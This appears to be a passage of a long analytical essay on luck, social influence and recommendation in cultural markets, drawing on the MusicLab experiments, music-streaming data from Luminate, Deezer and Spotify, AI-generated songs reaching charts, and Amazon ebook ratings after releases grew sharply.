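Nobody could have predicted before release which song would lead. After the first 100 plays the prediction is easy, because a song with 70 percent of them will very probably finish with 60 to 80 percent of the total. Someone who sees only the final chart could easily conclude that the leader was always the better song.

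### One market, run eight times

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have got lucky. Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that settling the question would require rerunning history several times from the book's release date. Salganik, Dodds and Watts had already done this on a small scale in their song experiment, known as MusicLab.

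Visitors to a website saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. They could click on a song, rate it while it played, and then download it for free. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. People in the control group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in the other eight also saw how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started from zero downloads, so each was a separate run of the same market.

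Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice, with 7,149 people and then 7,192, most of them young Americans. Each time, about 1,400 people were in the control group and about 700 in each of the others. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the groups that saw download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much easier to notice.

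| | Random grid with counts | Sorted list with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads (Gini coefficient) in the eight groups | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality:

Gini = (average gap between two songs' market shares) ÷ (2 × average market share)

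The measure of inequality is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has all the downloads. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight groups that saw download counts than in the control group. In the experiment with the sorted list, the control group's figure was 0.19.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by averaging the gap in a song's market share between every pair of groups, then averaging over all the songs. A song with 2, 4 and 9 percent of downloads in three groups has gaps of 2, 5 and 7 points, so its score is about 4.7. For comparison, they repeatedly split the control group into random halves and measured the gaps between them. Success was less predictable where people could see the counts. It was about 50 percent less predictable with the sorted list than with the random grid, although chance alone would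 produce a difference that large about 6 times in 100.

That 50 percent may partly reflect greater inequality, because gaps in market share also widen when shares become more unequal. The typical Gini coefficient rose by nearly half, from about 0.34 to 0.50. If the differences between songs and the differences between groups grow by the same proportion, the luck share stays the same. The sorted list may therefore have increased the gains from luck more than it increased luck's share of the variation. However, Salganik and colleagues judge, from plots of success against quality, that results became harder to predict. Copying of any kind should also raise the luck share in a large audience, because it preserves chance differences that would average out among independent listeners.

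Quality, measured by downloads in the control group, still limited the effect of luck. The best songs never did very badly in the other groups and the worst never did extremely well, but the rest could have almost any result. The songs' average ranks across the eight groups were also nearly the same in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. A record label could learn a lot about a song's appeal by averaging its results over eight separate worlds, but it can release the song in only one.

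Other researchers have found similar effects with pictures. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) let visitors vote for AI-generated hybrid animals, which nobody could have seen before. They divided visitors among 16 groups, half of which could see earlier votes. Seeing those votes made the results unpredictable and led the winners to take most of the votes. It also led some groups to develop local tastes, so copying didn't make every group prefer the same animals.

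### False popularity

Salganik and Watts tested whether a false report of early success could carry a song to the top, as early luck might. In this follow-up experiment, which Epstein and colleagues describe, they gave songs arbitrary false signals of popularity at the start. Some songs became popular because listeners followed these signals, but the best songs regained their popularity in the long run. The false signals also weakened the link between appeal and success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

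Listeners who ignore the counts can bring about such a recovery. In the example of two songs, suppose that B is better and that listeners who ignore the counts choose it 60 percent of the time, but A has 70 percent of the first 100 plays. If half of all later listeners ignore the counts, A's share falls to an average of about 41 percent by the 100,000th play, close to the 40 percent it would have had without copying. If only one in ten ignores them, A still has about 55 percent.

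*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a similar possibility, in which many people choose the most popular option but some resist and choose the best one. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the best option can eventually take the lead even if only a small minority chose it at first. This correction takes time, though, and a novel that earns most of its money in its first few weeks may be out of the shops before any correction happens.

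### Talented stars and lucky stars

Economists have two well-known explanations of why a few performers earn so much more than the rest. Sherwin Rosen's, from 1981, starts from small differences in talent. As Salganik and Watts summarise it, a great album costs a listener no more than a mediocre one, so nearly everybody can have the best. If 1,000 people each have $10 for one album and all find singer A very slightly better than singer B, A earns $10,000 and B earns nothing, even though an expert might struggle to tell them apart.

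Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars can arise among people of equal talent. In his account, listeners enjoy music more when they can talk about it with others who know it. If A and B are equally talented but 600 people know A's songs and 400 know B's, a newcomer who chooses A will have more people to talk to. That choice then gives the next newcomer a slightly stronger reason to choose A.

The eight MusicLab groups in effect reran history, which helps distinguish the two accounts. The same song did not win in every group, as it would have if Rosen's account were the whole story. Talent still made a difference, because the control group's favourites did better than other songs. Copying also accounted for much of the inequality between songs, since the Gini coefficient was 0.19 without visible counts and at least 0.45 with the sorted list.

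MusicLab doesn't directly test Adler's explanation, because its participants couldn't discuss the songs with one another on the site. They probably copied one another because they took a high download count as a sign that a song was worth hearing. Both this motive and Adler's make popular songs more popular. Real audiences have both motives and also see advertising and reviews, which is partly why Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment.

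In Rosen's account, a larger pool of works makes it more likely that someone slightly better will appear and take the market, and anyone who could judge talent precisely could predict the winner. In Adler's account, fans have little reason to leave the star they share for an equally good newcomer, so established stars are fairly safe, and luck mostly decides which of the many newcomers becomes the next star.

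### Shapiro's argument about choice

In the essay *Pareto to Creato*, industry analyst Doug Shapiro (2026) argues that people copy one another more when they have more to choose from, a claim absent from both earlier accounts. He says people now find most media on networks, where they can see what others choose. As the number of works grows, judging them all becomes harder, and a poor choice means missing more alternatives, so people rely more on outside signals such as brands, reviews and recommendations. In his view, popularity influences nearly all of these signals, so popular works gain even more and the distribution becomes steeper.

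Shapiro estimates that about 10 percent of titles get about 80 percent of consumption in corporate media, such as films and television series. In creator media, where anyone can upload, less than 1 percent of titles get 99 percent of consumption or revenue. He thinks the two have remained different because audiences don't treat them as substitutes. If generative AI gives independent creators studio production values, that separation may weaken, and corporate media could look more like YouTube. He expects fewer, bigger hits and more risk for the companies that pay for them.

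Shapiro (2025) adds a motive close to Adler's in a draft chapter of his book *Infinite Content*, where he describes popularity both as a sign of quality and as "social currency". He was more doubtful in his 2023 essay in Every, where he questioned how much anyone gains directly when many other people watch the same show.

The gap between the two estimates is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because sites where anyone can upload have many titles that nobody watches. Those titles raise the top 1 percent's share of the audience even if every other title keeps the same viewers.

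Some figures in Every's essay suggest instead that demand has become less concentrated. The top 10 percent of Netflix's original series accounted for about 95 percent of worldwide demand for its original series in 2018, 85 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2022. Over that period Netflix invested in more programmes, raising its annual spending on content from $13 billion to $17 billion, but its audience also became more international, which would spread demand across more local series. On Spotify, the combined share of streams held by the three major labels and Merlin, a partnership of independent labels, fell from 87 percent in 2017 to 77 percent in 2021. Because this share is measured by company, it is weak evidence of how streams are spread across individual songs.

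Cinema became more concentrated between 2000 and 2022, even though filmgoers choose among few films. Shapiro attributes this to how expensive it is to waste an evening out. If that is true, a market can become concentrated without offering many works.

### Whether longer menus make people copy more

MusicLab can't show whether the number of songs changes the effect of copying, because every group had the same 48 songs. Salganik and colleagues suspect that offering so few songs weakened the effect, but they didn't test this.

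In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) varied the number of options, using lines rather than cultural works. They showed people between two and six lines for three seconds and paid them for picking a long one. Participants chose once, saw what the rest of their group had chosen, and then chose again. After seeing the others' choices, they changed a little over 10 percent of their decisions when there were two lines, more than 25 percent when there were four, and almost 30 percent when there were six.

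It also took a smaller share of the others to persuade participants when there were more lines to choose from. People had an even chance of choosing a line when 75 percent of the others had chosen it if there were two lines, but 35 percent was enough if there were six. This makes sense because, if people picked at random, each line would attract about half of them when there were two and about a sixth when there were six. A line chosen by 35 percent is therefore less popular than chance would predict among two lines, but about twice as popular as chance would predict among six.

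This supports the direction of Shapiro's argument, but the increase soon slows. The curve that Muthukrishna and colleagues fitted to their results is

share of decisions that change = 0.40 − 0.60 ÷ number of options

The curve flattens at 40 percent and is within a percentage point of that with 60 options. If people copied in the same way when buying books, the rise in Amazon's monthly releases from 100,000 to 300,000 would make no noticeable difference. This extrapolates far beyond an experiment with 74 usable participants and at most six lines. The line task also had a correct answer, while readers can reasonably disagree about novels. Still, the pattern suggests that extra choice may have had most of its effect long before generative AI arrived.

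The number of works may matter less than the share of them that people can try. According to Epstein and colleagues, Antenore and others found no evidence of social influence in a version of MusicLab with only ten songs, all of which participants could hear. Krumme and others reanalysed the original experiment and found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Someone who has heard every song doesn't need the counts to choose what to try. But the ten-song experiment also took place in a supervised laboratory, where people may concentrate harder than they do at home.

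A third MusicLab experiment fits this explanation. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international than the original participants. Those who could see download counts listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the earlier experiment with the same sorted list. Inequality was about the same, but success seems to have been more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from being overlooked. This is more a reasonable guess than a finding, because only two groups could see counts and the audience differed from the original one in many ways.

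#### When people copy from a short menu

People sometimes copy even when they can easily see every option. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) showed 1,008 participants up to 12 small black-and-white images at a time. Each person chose one, changed 1 to 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. When people could see how often others had picked each image, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

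These participants had a particular reason to care about popularity. They were asked to make images that later participants would choose, so they could learn about their audience from earlier choices. In this they were more like an author studying the bestseller list than like a reader. Picks based on popularity mainly replaced random picks, while picks based on the images themselves hardly declined. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people used the counts when they had no strong preference.

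Seeing how popular images were also changed what people made. The odds that a participant turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16 percent lower, and the odds of extending a pattern already in the image were 18 percent higher. As a result, the images on offer became less varied. If authors respond to sales charts in the same way, their books will become more alike, which would make success depend more on luck.

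#### Fewer early tries for each work

A larger pool could add luck even if people became no more inclined to copy one another. Suppose 1,000 early listeners each try five songs at random, and they download 60 percent of the strong songs they try and 40 percent of the weak ones. In a pool of 50 songs, each song gets an average of 100 tries. With 100 tries each, a strong song gets more downloads than a weak one over 99 percent of the time.

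In a pool of 5,000 songs, each song gets one try on average. After one try each, the strong song is ahead of the weak one only 36 percent of the time, behind it 16 percent of the time, and level with it the other 48 percent. If later listeners copy these early counts, their choices will be based on something close to noise.

This seems a better argument for the third premise than the claim that more choice makes people copy more, because it needs only an audience that grows more slowly than the pool. But the added songs must also take early tries away from the others. If the 4,950 added songs go unheard, the original 50 still get 100 tries each and luck matters as much as before. None of these experiments varied the number of cultural works while keeping the audience the same, so the size of the effect is unknown.

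### What recommendation changes

With 300,000 books to choose from, people mostly look at what a shop or streaming service shows them, which depends on the company's recommendation system. Some systems suggest what similar customers chose, a method called collaborative filtering. Others match the works' attributes, such as genre or mood, and many do both. The essay in Every predicts that distributions will be steeper where collaborative filtering dominates, because it steers people toward popular works even if they never look at a chart.

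Comparisons between platforms are consistent with this. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, found that creators' earnings were more concentrated on YouTube and Instagram, which rely on powerful recommendation systems, than on Twitter and Patreon. Typical earnings were also lower on YouTube and Instagram. But the platforms differ in many other ways. For example, people usually come to Patreon to support a creator they already follow, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to recommendation.

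Personalised systems can also lead people to different works. Epstein and colleagues cite research by Holtz and others in which personalised recommendations made each person's listening less varied but increased the differences between people. Suppose three people each play the same three hits, one rock, one jazz and one folk. A recommender then gives each person three less familiar songs from a single genre, a different one for each person based on their tastes. Each now hears a narrower range of music, but their nine plays are spread across nine songs instead of three. However, a recommender could also concentrate attention by sending every jazz fan to the same jazz hit.

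The order in which a site lists works may matter more than the popularity figures beside them. In the sorted version of MusicLab, popular songs had high counts and also appeared near the top of the page. Epstein and colleagues summarise experiments that separated the two. In those experiments, position had about twice the effect of social influence, and ranking did more to make success unpredictable. When researchers ranked works by quality and also displayed popularity, high-quality works could become blockbusters.

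A good ranking therefore reduces luck without necessarily reducing concentration. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) makes the same point about popularity in general, that people who follow it will concentrate on the few works at the top even when the most popular works are also the best. To reduce luck, a platform would have to learn which works are good before their early counts diverge, for instance by showing every new work to a minimum number of people. Epstein and colleagues did something like this with their hybrid animals, giving the newest ones half of the 60 places on each visitor's page. Showing each of Amazon's 300,000 monthly ebooks to 100 readers would take 30 million showings a month, and far more reading time than readers are likely to volunteer. A platform can also exclude some works from its recommendations, as Deezer does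 with fully AI-generated tracks.

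## Whether attention is already saturated: the case of music streaming

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Music streaming is a clear example. A subscriber can play any of a vast number of tracks at no extra charge, so only time limits how much they can listen to.

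"Saturated" attention can mean that audiences have no more time to give, so every play of a new song replaces a play of another. This supports the argument that a larger pool lowers each work's odds. The term can also mean that most songs already go unheard, so adding more unheard songs changes nothing, which opposes that argument.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose the people in a small town always play 10,000 songs a day. If new songs get 2,000 of those plays, the old songs lose a fifth of theirs. If nobody plays the new songs, the old ones lose nothing, even though people's time is just as limited. In the earlier formula for an old work's sales, (1 + d) ÷ (1 + a × w), fixed time means that d, the growth in demand, is zero, and unheard new works mean that w, an added work's chance relative to an old one's, is close to zero.

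The effect of added works on the odds of a hit depends on how much attention they get as a group, and that can be large even if most of them go unheard. If 99.9 percent of 40 million new tracks flop, the other 40,000 could still take a large part of all listening.

### Total listening is still growing

Luminate counted 5.1 trillion audio streams worldwide in 2025, 9.6 percent more than in 2024. Streams grew 4.6 percent in the United States and 11.6 percent elsewhere, and they kept growing at almost the same rates in the first half of 2026. Total attention on streaming services is therefore not fixed.

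Total plays can grow without each person listening for longer. Many of the extra plays probably come from new users in countries where streaming is still spreading, and others replace downloads or radio. The slower American growth suggests that a mature market is closer to its limit. Some streams also have no listener. Deezer classed 8 percent of streams on its service in 2025 as fraudulent.

The number of tracks grew by 18 or 25 percent, depending on which of Luminate's conflicting totals one uses, and listening grew more slowly. Average plays per track therefore fell by about 7 percent on the lower figure or 12 percent on the higher one. The average is about 20,000 plays a year, but the median track got little more than ten.

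### Where the plays go

The table shows how plays in 2025 were distributed across the 253 million tracks, based on Luminate's count of tracks at each level.

| Plays in 2025 | Tracks | Share of tracks | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 million | 22% | 0% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 168.5 million | 67% | under 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 28.8 million | 11% | 11% to 31% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 0.2% | 49% |
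| More than 50 million | 12,300 | 0.005% | 19% to 40% |

Luminate gives the share of plays only for the 541,000 tracks. The other shares are limits calculated from the number of tracks in each play-count band. For example, even if every track was at the top of its band, the 168.5 million tracks with 1 to 1,000 plays can't have had more than 48 billion plays in total, which is less than 1 percent of 5.1 trillion. Similarly, Spotify said that tracks with at least 1,000 plays a year account for 99.5 percent of its streams, according to Music Business Worldwide.

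Nearly all the recent growth in the catalogue has been in tracks with few plays. In 2023, 158.6 million of 184 million tracks had no more than 1,000 plays, according to Music Business Worldwide's *How many tracks were streamed less than 1,000 times on music services*. Over the next two years the catalogue grew by 69 million tracks, but the number with more than 1,000 plays grew by about 4 million. Part of the increase may come from changes in which recordings Luminate counts. Even so, the claim about unheard works is plainly right about the typical added track.

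It could still be wrong about hits if the few added tracks that succeed push out others. The next table compares growth in the number of tracks that passed various thresholds. The 2024 figures come from subtracting the increases that Luminate reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 215 million | 253 million | 18% |
| All plays | 4.7 trillion | 5.1 trillion | 9.6% |
| Tracks with at least 1,000 plays | 27.5 million | 29.4 million | 7% |
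| Tracks with at least 10 million plays | 63,800 | 70,600 | 11% |
| Tracks with at least 50 million plays | 11,300 | 12,300 | 9% |

The number of tracks with at least 10 million plays rose 11 percent, which was close to the 9.6 percent growth in listening and slower than the growth in the number of tracks. If people had played every track 9.6 percent more, the number reaching 10 million plays would have risen by about 10 percent, because many tracks are just below that level. The added tracks therefore seem to have had little effect on the number of big hits. The number with at least a billion plays fell slightly, to 29, but that is too few tracks to show a trend.

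The average odds of reaching 10 million plays in a year fell from about 1 in 3,370 to 1 in 3,580, but among tracks with at least 1,000 plays they rose slightly, from 1 in 430 to 1 in 416. The growing share of tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays accounts for the whole fall in the average. This is less reassuring for a musician about to release a song, because nobody knows beforehand which songs will reach 1,000 plays. These totals also can't show whether the same songs would have been hits if fewer had been released.

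The added tracks made some difference at lower play counts. By the same calculation, extra listening alone would have raised the number of tracks with 1,000 plays by around 4 percent, but the number rose by 7 percent, so several hundred thousand more tracks than expected found a small audience.

### Old songs as competitors

New songs compete with decades of older ones. Luminate found that only 43 percent of American streams in 2025 went to tracks released in the previous five years. It looked only at the 500,000 most-played tracks, so it left out most new uploads but few plays. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", from 1977, was the country's 28th most-played song that year.

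American plays of music no more than 18 months old fell by 1.6 percent in 2025, from 339.3 billion to 334 billion, while total American plays rose. The number of new tracks arriving each day grew by at least 7 percent. The average new track therefore got about 8 percent fewer American plays than a year earlier, which is the kind of dilution that the claim about fixed time predicts.

The extra tracks may not be the cause, though. The average would fall even if listeners ignored them. The total for new music may have fallen in 2025 because 2024 was unusually strong. Luminate notes that Taylor Swift, Billie Eilish and Dua Lipa all released albums in spring 2024. Plays of new music also fell in 2021, before the current AI song generators existed. The 2025 total was still 1.8 percent above that of 2023.

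Added songs also take some of their plays from older music, so other new releases lose less. Music up to 18 months old gets about 24 percent of American plays. If an added song took plays from all other songs in proportion to their popularity, about three quarters would come from older music and a quarter from other recent releases. The actual share from recent releases is probably higher, because people looking for new music choose among new songs.

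### AI tracks on Deezer

Deezer's detector allows a more direct test. AI tracks now make up about half of uploads there but get only 1 to 3 percent of streams, Deezer reports. Applying the 2025 fraud rate of up to 85 percent gives a genuine share of

0.15 × 1% to 0.15 × 3%, or about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams

"Up to" means the fraud rate could be lower. If it were 70 percent, the genuine share would be 0.3 to 0.9 percent.

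Comparing AI music's share of uploads (half) with its share of listening (less than half a percent) is unfair to AI music, because uploads are new tracks, whereas streams cover the whole catalogue, including older songs such as "Dreams". A new song by an unknown human singer also gets a tiny share of all streams.

Comparing AI tracks with other new music is fairer. If Deezer's users give new music 24 percent of their plays, as Americans do, AI tracks get about 0.6 to 1.9 percent of genuine plays of new music. AI tracks made up roughly two fifths of the tracks Deezer received between January 2025 and August 2026, so the average AI track would have had only about 1 to 3 percent as many genuine plays as the average other new track. In the earlier notation, w would be between 0.01 and 0.03, far below the estimates for books. Even if every genuine play of an AI track had replaced a play of another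 new song, the other new songs would have lost less than 2 percent of their plays.

This estimate is rough, and Deezer's policy has lowered it. The company removes detected AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and keeps them out of its editors' playlists, and it attributes their small share of streams to this exclusion. To play one of these tracks, a user has to search for it, follow a link or find it in a playlist that somebody else made. People may therefore listen to much less AI music on Deezer than they would if the service recommended it like any other music.

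The sound of AI music doesn't obviously explain its small share either. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of people couldn't tell the difference in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. The test used only three songs, but the result suggests that at least some AI tracks could pass unnoticed on an ordinary playlist. Knowing the music's origin may matter more. In a survey by Luminate, 44 percent of American listeners said they would be less interested in music if they knew it was produced with generative AI.

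The playlists of people who come to Deezer from other services suggest that AI music has reached many listeners elsewhere. Of more than 53,000 people who switched in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. By contrast, 74 percent of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

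However, this figure counts anyone with even one AI track. If each of those people had one AI track among 500 saved songs, AI would make up only about 0.1 percent of the group's saved music. People who switch services may also be more adventurous than those who stay. The finding is consistent with AI having a small share of listening on other services, but it doesn't establish that.

### Filters and payment thresholds

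Other services also have rules that affect which tracks people hear and which earn money. Music Business Worldwide reports that since early 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in 12 months. Luminate's counts combine all services, so a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in total can't have had 1,000 on Spotify. At least 88 percent of tracks therefore earn no royalties on Spotify.

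The threshold makes fraud harder to hide. Someone with a million fake plays could once spread them over 10,000 tracks, with 100 plays each. Now a track with 100 plays earns nothing, so the fraudster can earn money from at most 1,000 tracks, each with at least 1,000 fake plays. Deezer instead increased payments to artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners.

Believe, which owns the distribution company TuneCore, argues that both rules take money from rising artists and give it to established ones. Others want Spotify to raise its threshold. The threshold probably has little direct effect on the odds of a hit, because a track with 900 plays a year was never close to becoming one. But it removes a small reward that might have encouraged a beginner to make a second song.

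Services also reject or delete tracks, as Spotify did with the 75 million spam tracks. The Korean services Melon, Genie Music and FLO reject songs made with prompts alone but accept AI-assisted songs without labeling them, according to *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026). In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks used for fraud and any that nobody has played for six months. It also plans to let users hide AI tracks from search results by the end of 2026, Wendel reports.

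If services had deleted all 55.3 million tracks that nobody played in 2025, a track's average odds of reaching 10 million plays would have risen from 1 in 3,580 to 1 in 2,800, but no musician would have gained a play. Removing fraudulent tracks does help other musicians, because those tracks take royalties from them. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations can also help, if listeners would otherwise have played them.

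The claim about unheard works depends partly on choices that companies can reverse. Added tracks go unheard because listeners have little time, most tracks have no promotion, and streaming services deliberately keep some of them out of sight. A service that began to recommend AI tracks freely, perhaps because they cost it less in royalties, could raise w even if listeners' tastes stayed the same.

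### AI songs on the charts

Several AI songs have reached charts despite all this, though the first ones mostly did so on charts with little competition. In November 2025, the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads with "Walk My Walk", which sold 2,500 copies that week. According to Luminate, the number one in the same week sold 5,200 copies in 2024 and 11,100 in 2020. A place on that chart has become much easier to get because few people buy downloads any more.

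In 2025, Xania Monet, a singer that the Mississippi poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones created with AI, became the first AI act on a Billboard radio chart. Her song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached the top 30 for adult R&B, and Jones reportedly received a $3 million advance.

Bigger hits followed in 2026. An Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with AI vocals and drums, reached number two on the Australian singles chart in May, according to Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). The track was still fourth in late August, after 16 weeks in the top 20.

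In November, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached number one on Melon's Top 100, Korea's most closely watched chart, and stayed there for more than a week. The previous best for an AI-assisted song was number 89. Pyo explains that the duo Glorywave, who have written for Korean singers for a decade, wrote the lyrics and used Suno to generate the melody, arrangement and vocals. They then reworked the melody and chords and corrected unnatural pronunciation in the vocals. The song had no established fans or television promotion, and it spread through short videos for nearly five months before reaching the top. The Korea Daily's *AI Ballad — Beats K-pop Idols to Win Music Show First Place* (2026) reports that it later beat K-pop groups to first place on an SBS television music programme.

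Such hits are still rare. The table lists the five most-played AI songs worldwide that Luminate identified in the first 24 weeks of 2026, including songs made with AI assistance.

| Song | Plays | World rank |
|---|---|---|
| "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)" | 228.3 million | 282 |
| "LET ME BE" | 85.7 million | 2,185 |
| "Entre tú y yo" | 33.1 million | 8,310 |
| "VALHALLA CALLING" | 32.6 million | 8,479 |
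| "Livin' on Borrowed Time" | 32.4 million | 8,558 |

Only five of the 8,558 most-played songs in the world were therefore AI songs, or about 1 in 1,700. Most of the others are probably older songs that built their audiences before AI music existed, so the AI share among new hits must be higher. Luminate may also have missed songs whose makers didn't disclose using AI. Jaime Marconette, who runs its music research, says in Luminate's *2026 Midyear Report* (2026) that individual AI tracks haven't yet had a profound, long-term effect on what people listen to. The Korean number one came four months later, but it doesn't contradict that judgement about the whole market.

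These successes show that the average AI track is a poor guide to the best ones. Glorywave were experienced songwriters, and the "Like a Prayer" and "Papaoutai" tracks are versions of songs that millions of people already knew. A value of w near 0.01 describes a mass of uploads that includes a lot of fraud. For a skilled producer who spends weeks on one AI-assisted song, w could be close to 1 or higher. The danger to other musicians' rank hits comes from this small group and will grow if more professionals work this way.

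Charts can also exclude AI songs. After the success of "Like a Prayer", the Australian Recording Industry Association barred wholly AI-generated tracks, and it now requires that humans write the song and perform the lead vocal and primary instruments. The international industry federation had published similar principles in July. Such a ban gives the chart slot back to human musicians, which by definition restores the odds of a rank hit. But people can keep listening to a song after it is removed from the chart, so the ban doesn't return its plays to human musicians.

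### Musicians who reach an income threshold

Spotify's payments show that the number of threshold hits has grown for musicians as well as for songs. More than 13,800 artists generated at least $100,000 in royalties there in 2025, nearly 1,400 more than the year before, according to Spotify (2026). That is a rise of about 11 percent. Total payments rose by a little over 10 percent, to more than $11 billion, so the number of hits kept pace with demand, as it did for songs.

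Growth since 2017 has been much larger, as these figures from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) show.

| Royalties in the year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 | 3.3-fold |
| More than $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 | 3.5-fold |
| More than $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 | 3.2-fold |
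| More than $1 million | 460 | 1,540 | 3.3-fold |
| More than $5 million | 50 | 230 | 4.6-fold |
| More than $10 million | 10 | 80 | 8-fold |

More than 80 percent of the artists above $1 million never had a song in Spotify's daily global top 50. They count as hits by the threshold measure but not by rank. The number of musicians who can earn a good living outside the top 50 has tripled since 2017, although the chart itself has no more room than it did then.

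About 13 million people had uploaded at least one track to Spotify as of the 2025 figures, up from 12 million a year earlier. The odds that an uploader generated $100,000 in the year were therefore about 1 in 940, compared with about 1 in 970 the year before. Spotify rounds the number of uploaders so heavily that this difference does not show a change. The odds per creator seem to have held steady even as the odds per track fell, which is possible because the number of tracks grew faster than the number of people.

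The total of 13 million is a crude denominator, though, because it includes people who gave up years ago, and nearly 8 million of them have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify also estimates that it has 250,000 professional or aspiring professional artists, up from 225,000. About 5.5 percent of this group passed $100,000 in each year. But the estimate is based partly on counting artists who average at least 10,000 monthly listeners, so it leaves out many people who tried and failed, and it doesn't show whether it has become harder for a beginner to find an audience.

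A threshold in dollars also gets easier to pass as prices rise. Spotify raised its American subscription price in 2023 and again in 2024, after keeping it at $9.99 since 2011, so some of the growth in payments reflects higher prices rather than more listening. The royalties go first to labels, publishers and distributors, and Spotify doesn't know how much each artist keeps.

Infinite Catalog's *Louder & Clearer 2026* (2026) interprets the same data less favorably. The firm, which works with independent labels and publishers, divides Spotify's total payments by the number of artists who generated more than $1,000. The result fell from $36,496 in 2024 to $36,280 in 2025, which is 3.7 percent below its 2022 level, or about 12 percent below after adjusting for inflation.

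The drop in 2025 is too small to mean much. Spotify says only that it paid "more than $11 billion", and Infinite Catalog uses exactly $11 billion. If the real figure was $11.1 billion, the average rose to about $36,600. The fall since 2022 is larger, but rounding could explain much of it too.

An average like this can also fall without anyone earning less, if newcomers with small earnings pass the $1,000 mark and are counted in it. Infinite Catalog agrees that more artists joining is good, and blames much of the decline on Spotify's long refusal to raise prices.

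Infinite Catalog's evidence on concentration is more worrying for musicians in the middle. It estimates that artists earning over $1 million increased their share of all payments by 3.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and that artists earning between $100,000 and $500,000 lost the most. Only 90 more artists passed $1 million in 2025, compared with 200 in 2024. Most of the smaller tiers regained some share in 2025. Infinite Catalog suspects this happened because Spotify removed spam tracks, though it has no direct evidence. Fake artists probably earned small amounts, so they would have competed mainly with small artists.

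## Self-published books after releases tripled

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures for individual books, so nobody outside the company can count purchases the way Luminate counts plays. Two groups of researchers have found substitutes. Reimers and Waldfogel count how many customers rated each book, across ebooks of every kind, and find that AI has left readers slightly better off without visibly harming other books. The genre-fiction study, which supplied some of the earlier figures on authors' output, uses daily sales records from one of the five biggest publishers. It finds that novels with no AI text now earn less than such novels did two years earlier.

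### Ratings as a measure of use

Reimers and Waldfogel picked about 160 books at random from each of Amazon's 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025. They weighted the resulting 331,360 books to represent all 10.2 million ebooks released in those years. In February and April 2026, they recorded how many people had rated each one. More than half of the sampled books had no ratings.

Ratings follow sales only loosely. In a separate set of ebooks from 2017 to 2022, the correlation between the two (in logarithms) was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. Even a correlation of 0.6 means that ratings explain only 36 percent of the variation in sales. That is good enough for averages over thousands of books but poor for judging a single one. The January version also gives a formula for converting one into the other:

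log(sales) = 3.448 + 0.667 × log(ratings)

A book with 10 ratings has sold about 150 copies, and one with 100 ratings about 680, so differences in ratings exaggerate differences in sales. If AI books have 61 percent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, the formula implies that they sell about 47 percent fewer copies.

To compare old and new books fairly, Reimers and Waldfogel measured how fast ratings grew between February and April for books of each age, then projected every book's total ratings to six years after release. This assumes that books from 2025 will keep gaining readers as older books did. If AI books go out of date faster, the projection overstates their totals.

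Amazon said its internal figures did not show growth in releases on that scale, but it wouldn't share them, according to a New York Times report quoted on the data website FlowingData.

### Fast-growing and slow-growing categories

If the influx changed how much people read a typical new book, the change should be greater in categories where releases grew more. Reimers and Waldfogel first compared the fastest-growing quarter of categories with the rest. They then used the number of releases directly:

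log(use of a book) = category effect + month effect + b × log(releases in that category and month)

The month effect removes anything that affected all categories at once, such as a change in how Amazon asks for ratings. It also means each comparison is between books of the same age, so unadjusted ratings can be used to check the projection. The table shows b for different groups of books.

| Books compared | b | Change in use if releases triple |
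|---|---|---|
| Average book | −0.62 | falls by half |
| Ranked 1 to 200 in its category and month | close to 0 | no clear change |
| Ranked below about 600 | about 1.2 | rises almost fourfold |

The average new book is therefore much less popular in categories that grew quickly, but the 1,000th most popular book of the month is more popular than earlier books at that rank. Sales at that rank are still modest, with a mean of 397 copies over five years and a median of 57 in the January version.

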